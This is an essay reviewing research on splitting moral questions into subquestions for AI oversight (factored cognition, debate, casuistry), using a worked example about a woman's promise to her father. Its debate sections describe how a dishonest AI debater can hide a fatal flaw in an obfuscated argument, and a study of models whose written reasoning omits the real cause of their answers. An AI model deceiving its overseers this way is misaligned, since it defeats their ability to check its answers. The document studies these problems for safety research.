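A designer can compare two versions of one subquestion in an afternoon, but testing a whole tree of subquestions takes much longer. Ought spent more than a year giving volunteers questions that had been split into parts, and other researchers have since given such questions to language models. Almost none of the questions were moral, so the results mainly show how well people and models working in isolation can answer parts of questions in general.

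### Ten minutes each

In a progress report, Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, a web app that splits a question into a tree of workspaces. Seven to ten people took part in each session, mostly working on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

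The short time limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each workspace could receive and send, for example to 400 characters. This would keep Mara's nodes isolated without rushing the work. The root's 299-character summary about the hospital promise, from "Mara promised her father" to "How binding is the promise?", would fit within that limit, but the half page about that evening would not.

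Ought also had people work on problems in relay. Goldhaber and Evans describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. 103 programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for a stranger to continue from. In 48 hours of work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four. One player later recalled making the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, the player opened ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading.

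The low success rate is weak evidence against splitting. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the puzzles, some could not have solved them alone, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. One chain of 41 players made good progress on a puzzle, but one line of the code was wrong and nobody found it in ten minutes. A bad summary at the top of Mara's tree could go uncorrected in the same way. The programmers at least knew that something was wrong because the puzzle website would not accept their answer, but Mara's root would get no such message.

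### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to build answers from subquestions and asked them to judge finished answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Building an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of subquestions, which had little point if an expert or a trained model could already produce a good answer. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. A holist would doubt that this holds for Mara's case. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid one row at a time, but checking the answer "She may move him" seems to need the same weighing as reaching it.

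In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and whenever the experts gave different answers, another judge had to choose between them in the same way. Neither expert could lie about quotations from the review. After some months, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on a single tree for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and never reached an answer. Ought then had the experts agree to explore only one branch of each tree.

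Ought (2020) next ran a smaller experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought combined the judges' estimates for each step and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

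| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cut-offs afterwards to suit the results. For the largest trees, Ought also reports two other settings, which gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges assessing the same step disagreed widely. Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject a sound argument. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will accept a sound four-step argument only 66% of the time.

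Some of the errors are what a holist would expect. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Ought describes a general pattern in which a short quotation on its own could make a false claim seem more than 60% likely, although a reader of the whole review would put the probability below 10%. Often no other short quotation could correct the impression, because the relevant context was scattered through the review.

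Another review praised a film indirectly. One paragraph describes a woman's run of small humiliations, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger who gives away the plot of her novel. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Mara's half page about the hospital is similar, since no single sentence shows whether her father was bullying her or was terrified. Ought expected larger trees to convey such effects but did not test this. Indirect or ambiguous evidence was also only one of the problems. At one setting, the method wrongly rejected twelve true claims, and the experts' own mistakes in building the arguments contributed to eight of those rejections.

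The experiments ended there. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that human work was too expensive for Ought's goals, and describes factored cognition and debate as "yet unproven". Ought had started building Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later helped researchers read papers. The researcher Wei Dai commented on the post announcing the film results (Evans, 2020) that they did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned.

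A modest form of the idea survived in Elicit. In *AMA Ought*, a public question session, the staff described how to split the question "Was this a double-blind study?" until a model only has to check whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who supervises such a program, finds the component that is failing and splits it further. Both depend on somebody being able to recognize a wrong answer. A person can check whether a paragraph mentions a placebo by reading it, but can't check whether the promise still binds Mara that way, because no paragraph of her account states it.

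### Models that answer in isolation

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison using an early version of Claude. The model used three methods to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether one band had formed before another. In the first, it reasoned step by step and then answered. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it wrote a list of subquestions and answered each in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. It could include earlier answers in later subquestions, and it then answered the original question using all the subquestions and their answers.

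The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, as it should if the model was relying on it. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the suggestion, its written reasoning had left out the real cause.

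| | Step by step | Subquestions in one text | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions barely lowered the model's accuracy, but isolating them lowered it by nearly four points. Although the two conditions differed in other ways too, part of the loss occurred because the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, failed to get an answer, and then repeated the question instead of adding the missing context. Even so, the model did better with isolated subquestions than the 79.7% it scored when it was given worked examples and answered without reasoning.

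Isolation also helped, because a misleading hint in the original question reached the nodes only if the model copied it into a subquestion. Mara's brother insists that she keep her word, and a model that reads this first may favor his view in every later answer. A node asked only where her father would fare better doesn't receive the brother's opinion, so the opinion can't affect its answer. But isolation would also keep out the refused operation, since a tree has no automatic way to block bad influences while letting relevant facts through.

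Radhakrishnan and colleagues also mention a study closer to moral judgment. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2022) greatly improved a model's detection of hate speech by splitting the task into several subtasks. Whether a message is hateful is a partly evaluative question, and it divides naturally into parts because the answer depends on what the message says and whom it targets. The researchers could score the model's answers because people had already labelled the messages.

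More recent work shows that splitting helps most when a task is too long to do in one go. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B split a problem into pieces, split those again until they were small, then solved them and merged the results. One simple task was to pick out a given letter from every word in a list. Splitting didn't help on short lists, because the extra steps introduced more errors than they prevented. On longer lists, it beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning that used the same amount of computation. Splitting became the better method at between 20 and 50 words when the model had examples of the task, and at between 10 and 20 when it had only general examples. On a harder task, in which the model replaced words with their lengths and reversed the list, this happened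 at about six words.

Mara's pages are probably below the crossover for any current model, though a national policy on dementia care might be above it. The study also found that a mistake in one piece often carried through to the final answer. The researchers told the model to correct any errors it noticed while merging, which could catch an obvious error, such as a subproblem that asked for a list to be reversed but contained no list. If "The promise is very binding" were mistaken, nothing in the sentence would show it.

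*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports that models completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each model call worked on a single move, and several calls voted on each move. Without voting, even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would have had essentially no chance of finishing without an error. The result shows that models can complete a very long task even when each call works in isolation. But each call received all the information relevant to its move, and every move had one right answer. Voting removes errors that vary from call to call, but not errors that every call makes.

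Open-ended research is a better comparison for Mara's tree. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead model that sends several others to search for information and then combines their reports. On Anthropic's own test, this system did much better than one model working alone. At first, the lead model wrote instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", and some of the others misread the task or repeated one another's searches. Longer instructions helped. Anthropic still thought the system suited wide searches but was a poor fit for work in which all the models need the same context. A holist would describe moral judgment as work of that kind.

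### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Someone with enough time could have found the errors described so far. Suppose a debater defends the wrong verdict about Mara with a 100-step argument that fails if any step is false. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong, but the rules require her to dispute a particular step, and if she guesses, she has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one.

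Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. While running debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. In amplification, if a root sends each of the 100 steps to a different node, it will get back 100 reports that the step looks fine.

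*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why nobody can just check every step of an argument. An argument that is fairly short for an AI system to follow may be too long to write out in steps that a human can judge. Debaters therefore need a way to choose which path through those steps to explore.

Moral arguments can have a similar problem without any intent to deceive. In a series of 100 families like Mara's, each father might be very slightly calmer in respite care than the one before. The first father is terrified, and the promise clearly binds. A node that compares two neighbouring families will probably answer that such a small difference can't release anyone from a promise. If the root chains these answers together, its own answer will be that the promise is just as binding in the last family, where the father is happier than he has been in years. A reader who compared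 the first family with the last would see the difference at once.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each one but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues. In the example of 100 steps, an honest estimator who can't locate the error could give each step a probability of 99%. Multiplying these gives the conclusion a probability of only about 37%. To win, the prover has to show that some estimate is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

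Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win such a debate with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. The proof assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. A long chain in which every link is essential is unstable even when it is sound, because an estimator can give each link 99% and these small doubts compound into a large doubt about the conclusion. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument, and sometimes there may be none. An argument that depends on considerations as closely balanced as those in the earlier weighted sum for Mara's case is not stable, so the theorem does not guarantee that a prover defending the right verdict would win.

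### Dividing moral questions

Researchers who split up moral reasoning have mostly still given one model the whole case. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four collections of moral questions. Some prompts only asked for an answer, while others told the model how to reason, for example from first principles, or by considering a standard list of human values together with the demands of care for others. Prompts with an explicit moral structure generally made the answers more accurate. Training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones (distillation) passed on some of the benefit.

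Accuracy here means agreement with the answers supplied with each collection, which are easiest to trust in easy cases. The experiment also resembles the version of Radhakrishnan's test in which one model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single text. It suggests that going through considerations in order helps a model that has read the whole case, but it isn't evidence that five models that each read one paragraph would do as well. Kilov and colleagues also gave models the whole case when they had them go from relevant features to a verdict. Moral Composition Arena compared verdicts on parts and wholes but had no root to combine the verdicts on the parts.

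In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, which answered either alone or after discussion in groups of two or three. When a dilemma was about directly harming one person to benefit others, all six found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to outcomes. The groups of models shifted instead because they became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between people.

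A utilitarian may count this as progress, but it shows that consulting more copies can itself change the judgment. If Mara's root discussed her case with two others, they might give her promise less weight without any new fact or argument. Strict isolation would prevent such drift below the root, but allowing follow-up messages would let some discussion back in. A designer could have the nodes record their answers before any discussion and ask them to justify later changes.

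No one seems to have published a test of a full tree on moral questions. Such a test would compare the tree's verdicts with those of careful people who had read each case whole. Current models can run the tree cheaply, but paying the careful readers would be expensive, and they would disagree about some of the cases.

### When adding up beats the expert

The strongest evidence for splitting comes from studies of human judgment that are much older than language models. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared expert predictions with formulas that add up the relevant facts. In one study, people predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while adding the ten items together with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. In several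 of the comparisons, even formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and deciding which way each one counts, but bad at combining them. This supports dividing the work so that people at the nodes judge the considerations and a rule adds them up. Ross held nearly the opposite view, that the final decision rests with perception.

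The formulas work best when more of a given feature always counts in the same direction, whatever the other features are. Higher test scores, for example, predict better grades for weak and strong students alike. Holists would want to examine whether moral features meet this condition. A promise still meets it if being extracted under pressure only weakens the promise's force, although a sum may give the wrong answer in extreme cases. But Dancy thinks a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, which would violate the condition.

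Dawes also describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s about which bullets the police should use, which is as close as this literature comes to a moral question. Each side was arguing for a particular bullet. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked them to consider instead what they wanted a bullet to do, which was to stop an attacker without causing needless injury or endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each point without having to say which was best. Combining the ratings identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them badly or threaten bystanders. The result supports splitting, but the case was a lucky one. Because the new bullet was better on all three counts, people could prefer it to the old one without deciding how much injury a given amount of stopping power was worth. Mara's question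 would be just as easy if a care home could both keep her promise and help her son.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, 2019) describes the mediating assessments protocol, which combines separate assessments with a judgment of the whole. It is meant for decisions such as whether one company should buy another. The decision makers first choose a handful of separate things to assess. Others then assess each one on its evidence, as independently as possible, so that enthusiasm about one does not influence the rest. The decision makers discuss the whole only when all the assessments are ready, and they may then use their intuition.

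The protocol draws on interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined each recruit as a soldier, and gave an intuitive rating. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman reports that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the army's earlier interviews, and that the intuitive rating did just as well as the sum. This is encouraging for a root that has to weigh five answers as a whole, because it suggests that people's intuition improves when they judge the parts first.

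But each interviewer had met the recruit and scored all six traits, so the final intuition came from someone who knew the whole case, whereas Mara's root may have only five short reports. The army's results support making separate judgments before an overall one, but not assigning those judgments to people who can't see the rest of the case. To copy the interviews, a designer would have one reader go through all of Mara's pages, answer the five subquestions in order, and only then give a verdict.

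These studies also had outcomes to check against. The students earned grades and the recruits became good or bad soldiers, so researchers could show that the sum was right more often than the expert. Without the grades, Dawes's judges would have defended their predictions. If a formula and a thoughtful person disagree about Mara and there is no outcome to check, the formula may be correcting an inconsistent judge or missing something the judge saw.

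Some parts of Mara's question can be checked against later outcomes. If the answer at the f2 node is that her father will be calmer in a home, the staff can report six months later whether he is. With reports from enough families, a designer could learn whether separate assessments predict this better than one person's overall impression. School records could be used in the same way to check predictions about her son. But later events won't show whether Mara was free to break her promise. If her father thrives, her brother can still say that she wronged him, and she may have decided rightly on what she knew even if her father is miserable.

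## Would reasoning from precedent cases split more easily?

Even when no later event can show whether a verdict was right, people can compare it with verdicts they are already sure of. Casuistry is a method of settling new moral cases by comparing them with clear ones, called paradigms. Theologians and lawyers practised it from the fourteenth to the seventeenth century, but its name later came to mean arguing one's way out of any duty. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In a tree that worked this way, the subquestions would be about how Mara's case resembles other cases, instead of how much each consideration in it weighs.

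In Jonsen and Toulmin's account, a casuist starts with a paradigm, a case whose verdict is not in doubt, such as killing a stranger for his money. This creates a presumption against killing. The casuist then arranges other cases by how far they are from the paradigm, perhaps killing in a brawl, then killing a burglar, then killing in self-defence. At each step some circumstance changes, such as who acts, why, or by what means, and the casuist asks whether the change rebuts the presumption. Verdicts are nearly certain close to the paradigm and less certain further away. A case is hard when the paradigm fits it only loosely, or when several paradigms fit and support different verdicts, and Mara's case is hard in both ways.

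Both men had worked with the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 to advise on research. They report that the commissioners, who came from different professions and religions, usually agreed on which research was acceptable but disagreed about the principles that made it acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized", and Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Sunstein's account to support training AI systems on cases.

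This would help a designer, since the people who supply or check a tree's verdicts wouldn't have to agree on why promises bind. But the commissioners spent years discussing whole cases together, so their experience is weak evidence about people who work alone for fifteen minutes. They also used principles. Tom Beauchamp, co-author of a standard book on principles in medical ethics, notes that the commission struggled with principles for years, and its Belmont Report sets out three.

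### Mara's case beside three others

A tree could divide casuistry into five tasks.

1. Find settled cases that might bear on Mara's.
2. List what each has in common with hers.
3. List the differences.
4. Ask whether each difference strengthens, weakens or removes the presumption.
5. Give a verdict and say how strong it is.

Suppose the root sends Mara's pages to three nodes, each with a different paradigm.

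| | Deathbed promise | Promise under pressure | Promise overtaken by incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled case | A son freely promises his dying mother to keep her dog | A man withholds his sister's medicine until she promises him her share of a house | A wife promises never to interfere with her husband's pills, but he develops dementia and starts taking double doses |
| Presumption | He should keep the promise | She need not keep it | She may take charge of the pills |
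| Likenesses to Mara's case | A frightened parent, who can no longer release the child from the promise | A life at stake, and little real choice | Dementia, and a risk that keeping to the wording defeats the purpose |
| Differences | Her father is still alive, and keeping the promise is harming her son | Her father endangered only himself, wanted no money, and later relied on the promise | A care home is exactly what the promise was about |

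The node with the deathbed promise can test whether a difference matters by adding it to the paradigm case. Most people would say the son no longer had to keep the dog if the dog kept his own child awake every night, so the node reports only a weak presumption that Mara should keep her word.

The node with the extracted promise finds a partial resemblance. The man with the medicine was exploiting his sister, whereas Mara's father was probably terrified, and she let him turn down sheltered housing because he trusted her. The node reports that the pressure weakens her promise but doesn't cancel it.

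The paradigm of incapacity looks closest at first, because both men have dementia. But the husband with the pills was thinking of ordinary life, while a promise about care homes is mainly for a time when someone can't look after himself, so decline doesn't make that promise out of date in the same way. Still, the half page about the hospital and the calm week suggest that a good home could serve the promise's purpose. The node's output is a moderate presumption that she may move him to a home where staff answer when he calls.

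The root still has to weigh these three reports, but each comes from someone who read the whole case. The deathbed comparison included the harm to Mara's son although nobody had asked about him. Whoever answered the f1 node saw only the question about the promise and never learned that he existed.

### How a past decision can settle a new one

Lawyers in common-law countries reason from precedents, and computer scientists have tried to state exactly how. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, a program from the 1980s, compared trade-secret disputes along a set of dimensions. Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed its successor, CATO, to teach law students to argue from cases. CATO describes a case by its factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes a factor as a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other facts may defeat it. For example, it helps the defendant if a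 competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

A lawyer can argue that a precedent doesn't apply by pointing to a factor that helped the winning side and is missing from the new case, or one that favors the losing side and is present only in the new case. The other side may then argue that the difference matters little. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that CATO groups factors under more general ones, and lets one factor replace or cancel another only if both fall under the same general factor. Suppose the father in a precedent had said "I release you". Mara's father didn't say that, but he apologized for making a fuss, and her lawyer could argue that both facts fall under "he no longer held her to it".

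The philosopher John Horty's reason model describes how a precedent constrains later decisions. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out the model formally. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and a reason, which is the set of factors favoring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. The decision implies that this reason takes priority over all the opposing factors in the case taken together. Later decisions may add priorities but must not contradict the existing ones.

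Here is a small example. The factors k₁ and k₂ favour keeping the father at home, and the others favour moving him.

| Factor | | Ruth, an earlier case | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | She promised | Yes | Yes |
| k₂ | Her father relied on the promise | Yes | Yes |
| m₁ | He pressed her to make it | No | Yes |
| m₂ | He would be content in a home | Yes | Yes |
| m₃ | Caring for him is harming a child | Yes | Yes |
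| m₄ | She is ill herself | Yes | No |

Suppose a wise judge decided that Ruth could move her father, and gave m₂ and m₃ as the reason. Write > for "outweighs".

1. Ruth's case establishes that {m₂, m₃} > {k₁, k₂}.
2. Suppose someone now decides that Mara must keep her father at home. Only k₁ and k₂ support this, so the decision implies that {k₁, k₂} > {m₁, m₂, m₃}.
3. Whatever outweighs three factors on one side also outweighs any two of them, so {k₁, k₂} > {m₂, m₃}.
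4. This contradicts step 1, so Mara may move her father.

Horty also describes a stricter model, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls the result model. Under that model, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. Ruth's case therefore wouldn't bind Mara, who isn't ill, but it does under the reason model because the judge didn't rely on Ruth's illness. If Mara's father were also begging to stay, neither model would settle her case, because nobody has yet compared {m₂, m₃} with a promise, reliance and a plea together.

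A root that used the reason model wouldn't have to assign weights to factors or add them up, and two factors together could outweigh a promise even if neither did alone. But one precedent settles few cases: with five possible factors on each side, there are 961 combinations with at least one factor on each side, and Ruth's case settles 24 of them.

The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same side. If her father's pressure favoured keeping the promise, step 3 would fail, because outweighing all three factors would no longer imply outweighing the other two. Dancy thinks reasons can reverse like this. CATO partly solves a related problem. When the absence of a factor favours the other side, which is rare, it adds a separate factor for that side, much as Brown divided "happy" into "happy if virtuous" and "happy if vicious".

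Precedents may also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one earlier case requires a verdict for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. It resolves such conflicts by considering which court decided each case, and when. No court ranks moral verdicts, so Mara's root would have to choose between conflicting ones itself.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts build up a shared ordering of reasons through a piecemeal, distributed procedure. The courts divide the work between cases, not within each case as amplification does. Each judge hears a whole case and adds a little to an ordering that others can use. A tree could do the same for families like Mara's, but someone would first have to decide whether the evening in hospital counts as m₁. If a node records only "he pressed her", every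 later step lacks the forty years that might explain why he did so.

### What programs have done with cases

Bruce McLaren built two early programs for moral cases. Truth-Teller compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and wrote out their morally relevant similarities and differences. SIROCCO retrieved past cases and parts of a professional code that might be relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. People had to describe the cases in a form the programs could use, and McLaren left the verdict to a human. So the programs divided up roughly the first three of the five tasks, with people doing much of the noticing beforehand.

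*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on the legal version of the fourth task. The models were given pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors each, along with CATO's hierarchy. All six listed the differences between the cases perfectly. When asked whether one difference could be emphasized or played down, the five reasoning models were right 65% to 92% of the time. When they had to find every difference that mattered, they gave exactly the right list only 11% to 34% of the time.

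A tree may do this task better. In an example from the study, the two cases have four differences. If a separate node judged each difference, and their errors were independent, GPT-5, at 92% accuracy per difference, would get all four right about 72% of the time. No model scored above 34% when finding all the important differences in one go. Qwen3's reasoning model would gain less, rising from 34% to about 38%. Nobody has run this comparison, and the study's cases were already lists of factors, with formal rules for deciding which differences mattered. A node comparing Mara's pages with the story of the pills would have no such list or rules.

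Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed collecting cases to guide AI systems directly. They began with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law. Twenty legal experts discussed which features would affect how the system should answer. GPT-4 then wrote variations on the cases by changing those features, and members of the public were to judge possible responses and correct the variations. One question, from the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data, didn't mention children, but the experts wanted to know whether any users were minors. Experts could suggest variations on Mara's case, such as one in which the father had asked for the promise calmly, and people could judge each version as a whole. The paper doesn't test whether the resulting cases improve an AI system's answers.

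Two of the same researchers tested a related method in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; final version 2025). They asked people and language models to predict whether moderators of three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment, and how toxic each of two groups of social media users would find a post. A program retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar text. The person or model then marked which of these were true precedents, and those precedents determined the answer. The model judged each retrieved case in a separate prompt, so its procedure is close to a small tree in which each node compares two whole cases.

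In four of the five groups, the method matched the group's real decisions significantly better than applying written rules did. The gains were 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. In the same four groups, people who read the past cases and gave their own overall verdict did not do significantly better than people who used the rules. So mechanically combining judgments of overall similarity seems to have worked well.

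The exception was AmItheAsshole, a community where people ask whether they behaved badly. Letting precedents determine the answer did not significantly improve accuracy there, but people who read the cases and then gave their own overall verdicts were 20 points more accurate than people who used the rules. This result offers limited support for moral holism because participants were predicting which comments moderators removed, not judging who had behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's tolerance of doubtful comments may explain the result.

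### When the precedent pulls too hard

A past case can also mislead a node. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models written policies on matters such as refunds, with three past cases beside each request. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

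One customer wanted a refund for a computer game after three hours of play, because an update had removed a mode the shop had advertised. The three past cases involved the same complaint but had features that counted against a refund, such as 120 hours of play. The model approved the request in none of six tries when all three cases were recorded as "deny", but every time when they were recorded as "approve". Over 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by 42 percentage points on average.

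The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases came without recorded decisions, the model approved the new request 26 points less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request looked weaker beside the deserving cases. The effect was about the same size whether human annotators thought the request deserved approval or denial, so the model wasn't simply correcting itself.

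In a separate run, the researchers used past cases that were near-copies of a different request. Switching the recorded decisions changed approval by 9 points instead of 43, but the facts still shifted it by 22. Mara's paradigms are not near-copies of her case either, so the contrast in facts may be a greater danger than the recorded verdicts. Her father's refusal of an operation may look gentler than it was next to the case of a man who withholds his sister's medicine. The root could hide each paradigm's verdict until the node has listed the differences, and have another node compare Mara's case with a milder example of pressure.

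### Are moral judgments categorizations?

If people already judge new cases by their likeness to old ones, casuistry would give nodes a familiar task. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people judge an act by categorizing it as morally right, morally wrong or not morally relevant. On this account, they do so with the same general ability they use to decide what to pack in a suitcase. Repetition makes the categorizing automatic, and the resulting judgments can then look as if they came from principles.

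This theory also explains why some people insist that a harmless taboo act is wrong but can't give a reason. They have often heard that the act is wrong but rarely heard anyone discuss it. A node might be just as certain of a paradigm and just as unable to explain it, and would then have trouble saying which differences mattered.

McHugh and colleagues emphasize that context affects which properties people think of. In one experiment, people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that one was worn from use. The researchers conclude that categories have no fixed definitions, or even stable best examples. Dancy suggests that people learn which features are typical of right acts, but his suggestion would then need to allow what counts as typical to change with the situation. For the same reason, a permanent ranking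 of cases by how close they are to a paradigm case would be unreliable.

But a tree can use this effect. A reader with the story of the withheld medicine in mind will probably look for pressure in Mara's pages, and a reader with the story of the pills in mind will think about what her promise was for. The paradigm helps each reader notice something that a question about the promise alone might not bring to mind. MJAC is a theory built mostly from existing findings, and it describes how people judge rather than how well they judge.

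### Is likeness easier to judge than weight?

Any two cases are alike in countless ways. Mara and the son with the dog both made promises to a parent, and they may both have done so on a Thursday. A similarity or difference counts only if it affects whether the promise binds, and deciding that requires understanding both cases. When a node decides that it matters little that Mara's father endangered only himself, it has also weighed the pressure he put on her, which it wasn't asked to do.

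The comparison may still be easier than judging how much a factor weighs on its own. Someone can tell which of two bags is heavier without knowing what either weighs, and a node can judge that Mara had more choice than the sister without deciding how much choice a binding promise requires. But the answer applies only to that pair of cases. The case of the son with the dog shows that harm to a child can override a promise that mattered little. A node that concludes that any such harm overrides any promise makes the mistake Kagan warned about.

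Choosing the paradigms also brings back the problem of moral salience. *Getting Down to Cases*, a critical account of Jonsen and Toulmin's method, lists the difficulty of picking out morally significant cases among the method's problems. If Mara's root has read only her first paragraph, it may find the deathbed promise and the husband with the pills, because that paragraph mentions a promise and dementia. It won't look for a case about pressure, because the operation is on page 2. Retrieval by similar wording could do worse, returning stories about care homes and missing the one about a sister's share of a house.

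For a case as short as Mara's, the root could avoid choosing among paradigms. The designer could keep a library of 100 varied paradigms and give each one to a different node, along with all of Mara's pages. At fifteen minutes per node, this would take 25 hours of work. Most nodes would report that their paradigm has no bearing on her case, but the node with the extracted promise would probably find the operation, even if no one had suspected it was there. The nodes would still miss anything that no paradigm in the library brought to mind. The library would also be much less useful for a case too long for one node to read.

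## What do defenders of amplification reply?

Each node in such a library reads all of Mara's pages and judges her whole case. Defenders of amplification can reply that their schemes have always allowed this. In HCH, a person may consult copies of herself but doesn't have to, so any node can read, think and answer on its own. If moral questions call for undivided judgment, a sensible root will answer them without splitting them up.

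### Splitting is optional

One simple argument is that the option to split can't hurt, because a root with assistants can ignore them and do everything a person without assistants can do. So a tree should do at least as well as one careful reader, and better whenever some of the help is useful.

But the root has to ignore its assistants in the right cases. Suppose one person working alone judges 70% of moral cases correctly. Half of the cases split well and half split badly, and a tree judges 85% of the first kind correctly and 50% of the second. A root that always splits will be right 67.5% of the time, which is worse than working alone. A root that splits only the cases that split well, and judges the rest alone, will be right 77.5% of the time. To beat 70%, the root has to identify each kind correctly more than about 57% of the time.

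This can be hard, because whether a case splits well depends on how its considerations interact, and Mara's first paragraph makes hers look like one that does. Using assistants also takes time. If her pages take eight minutes to read and five answers take a minute each, a root with fifteen minutes has two left for thinking.

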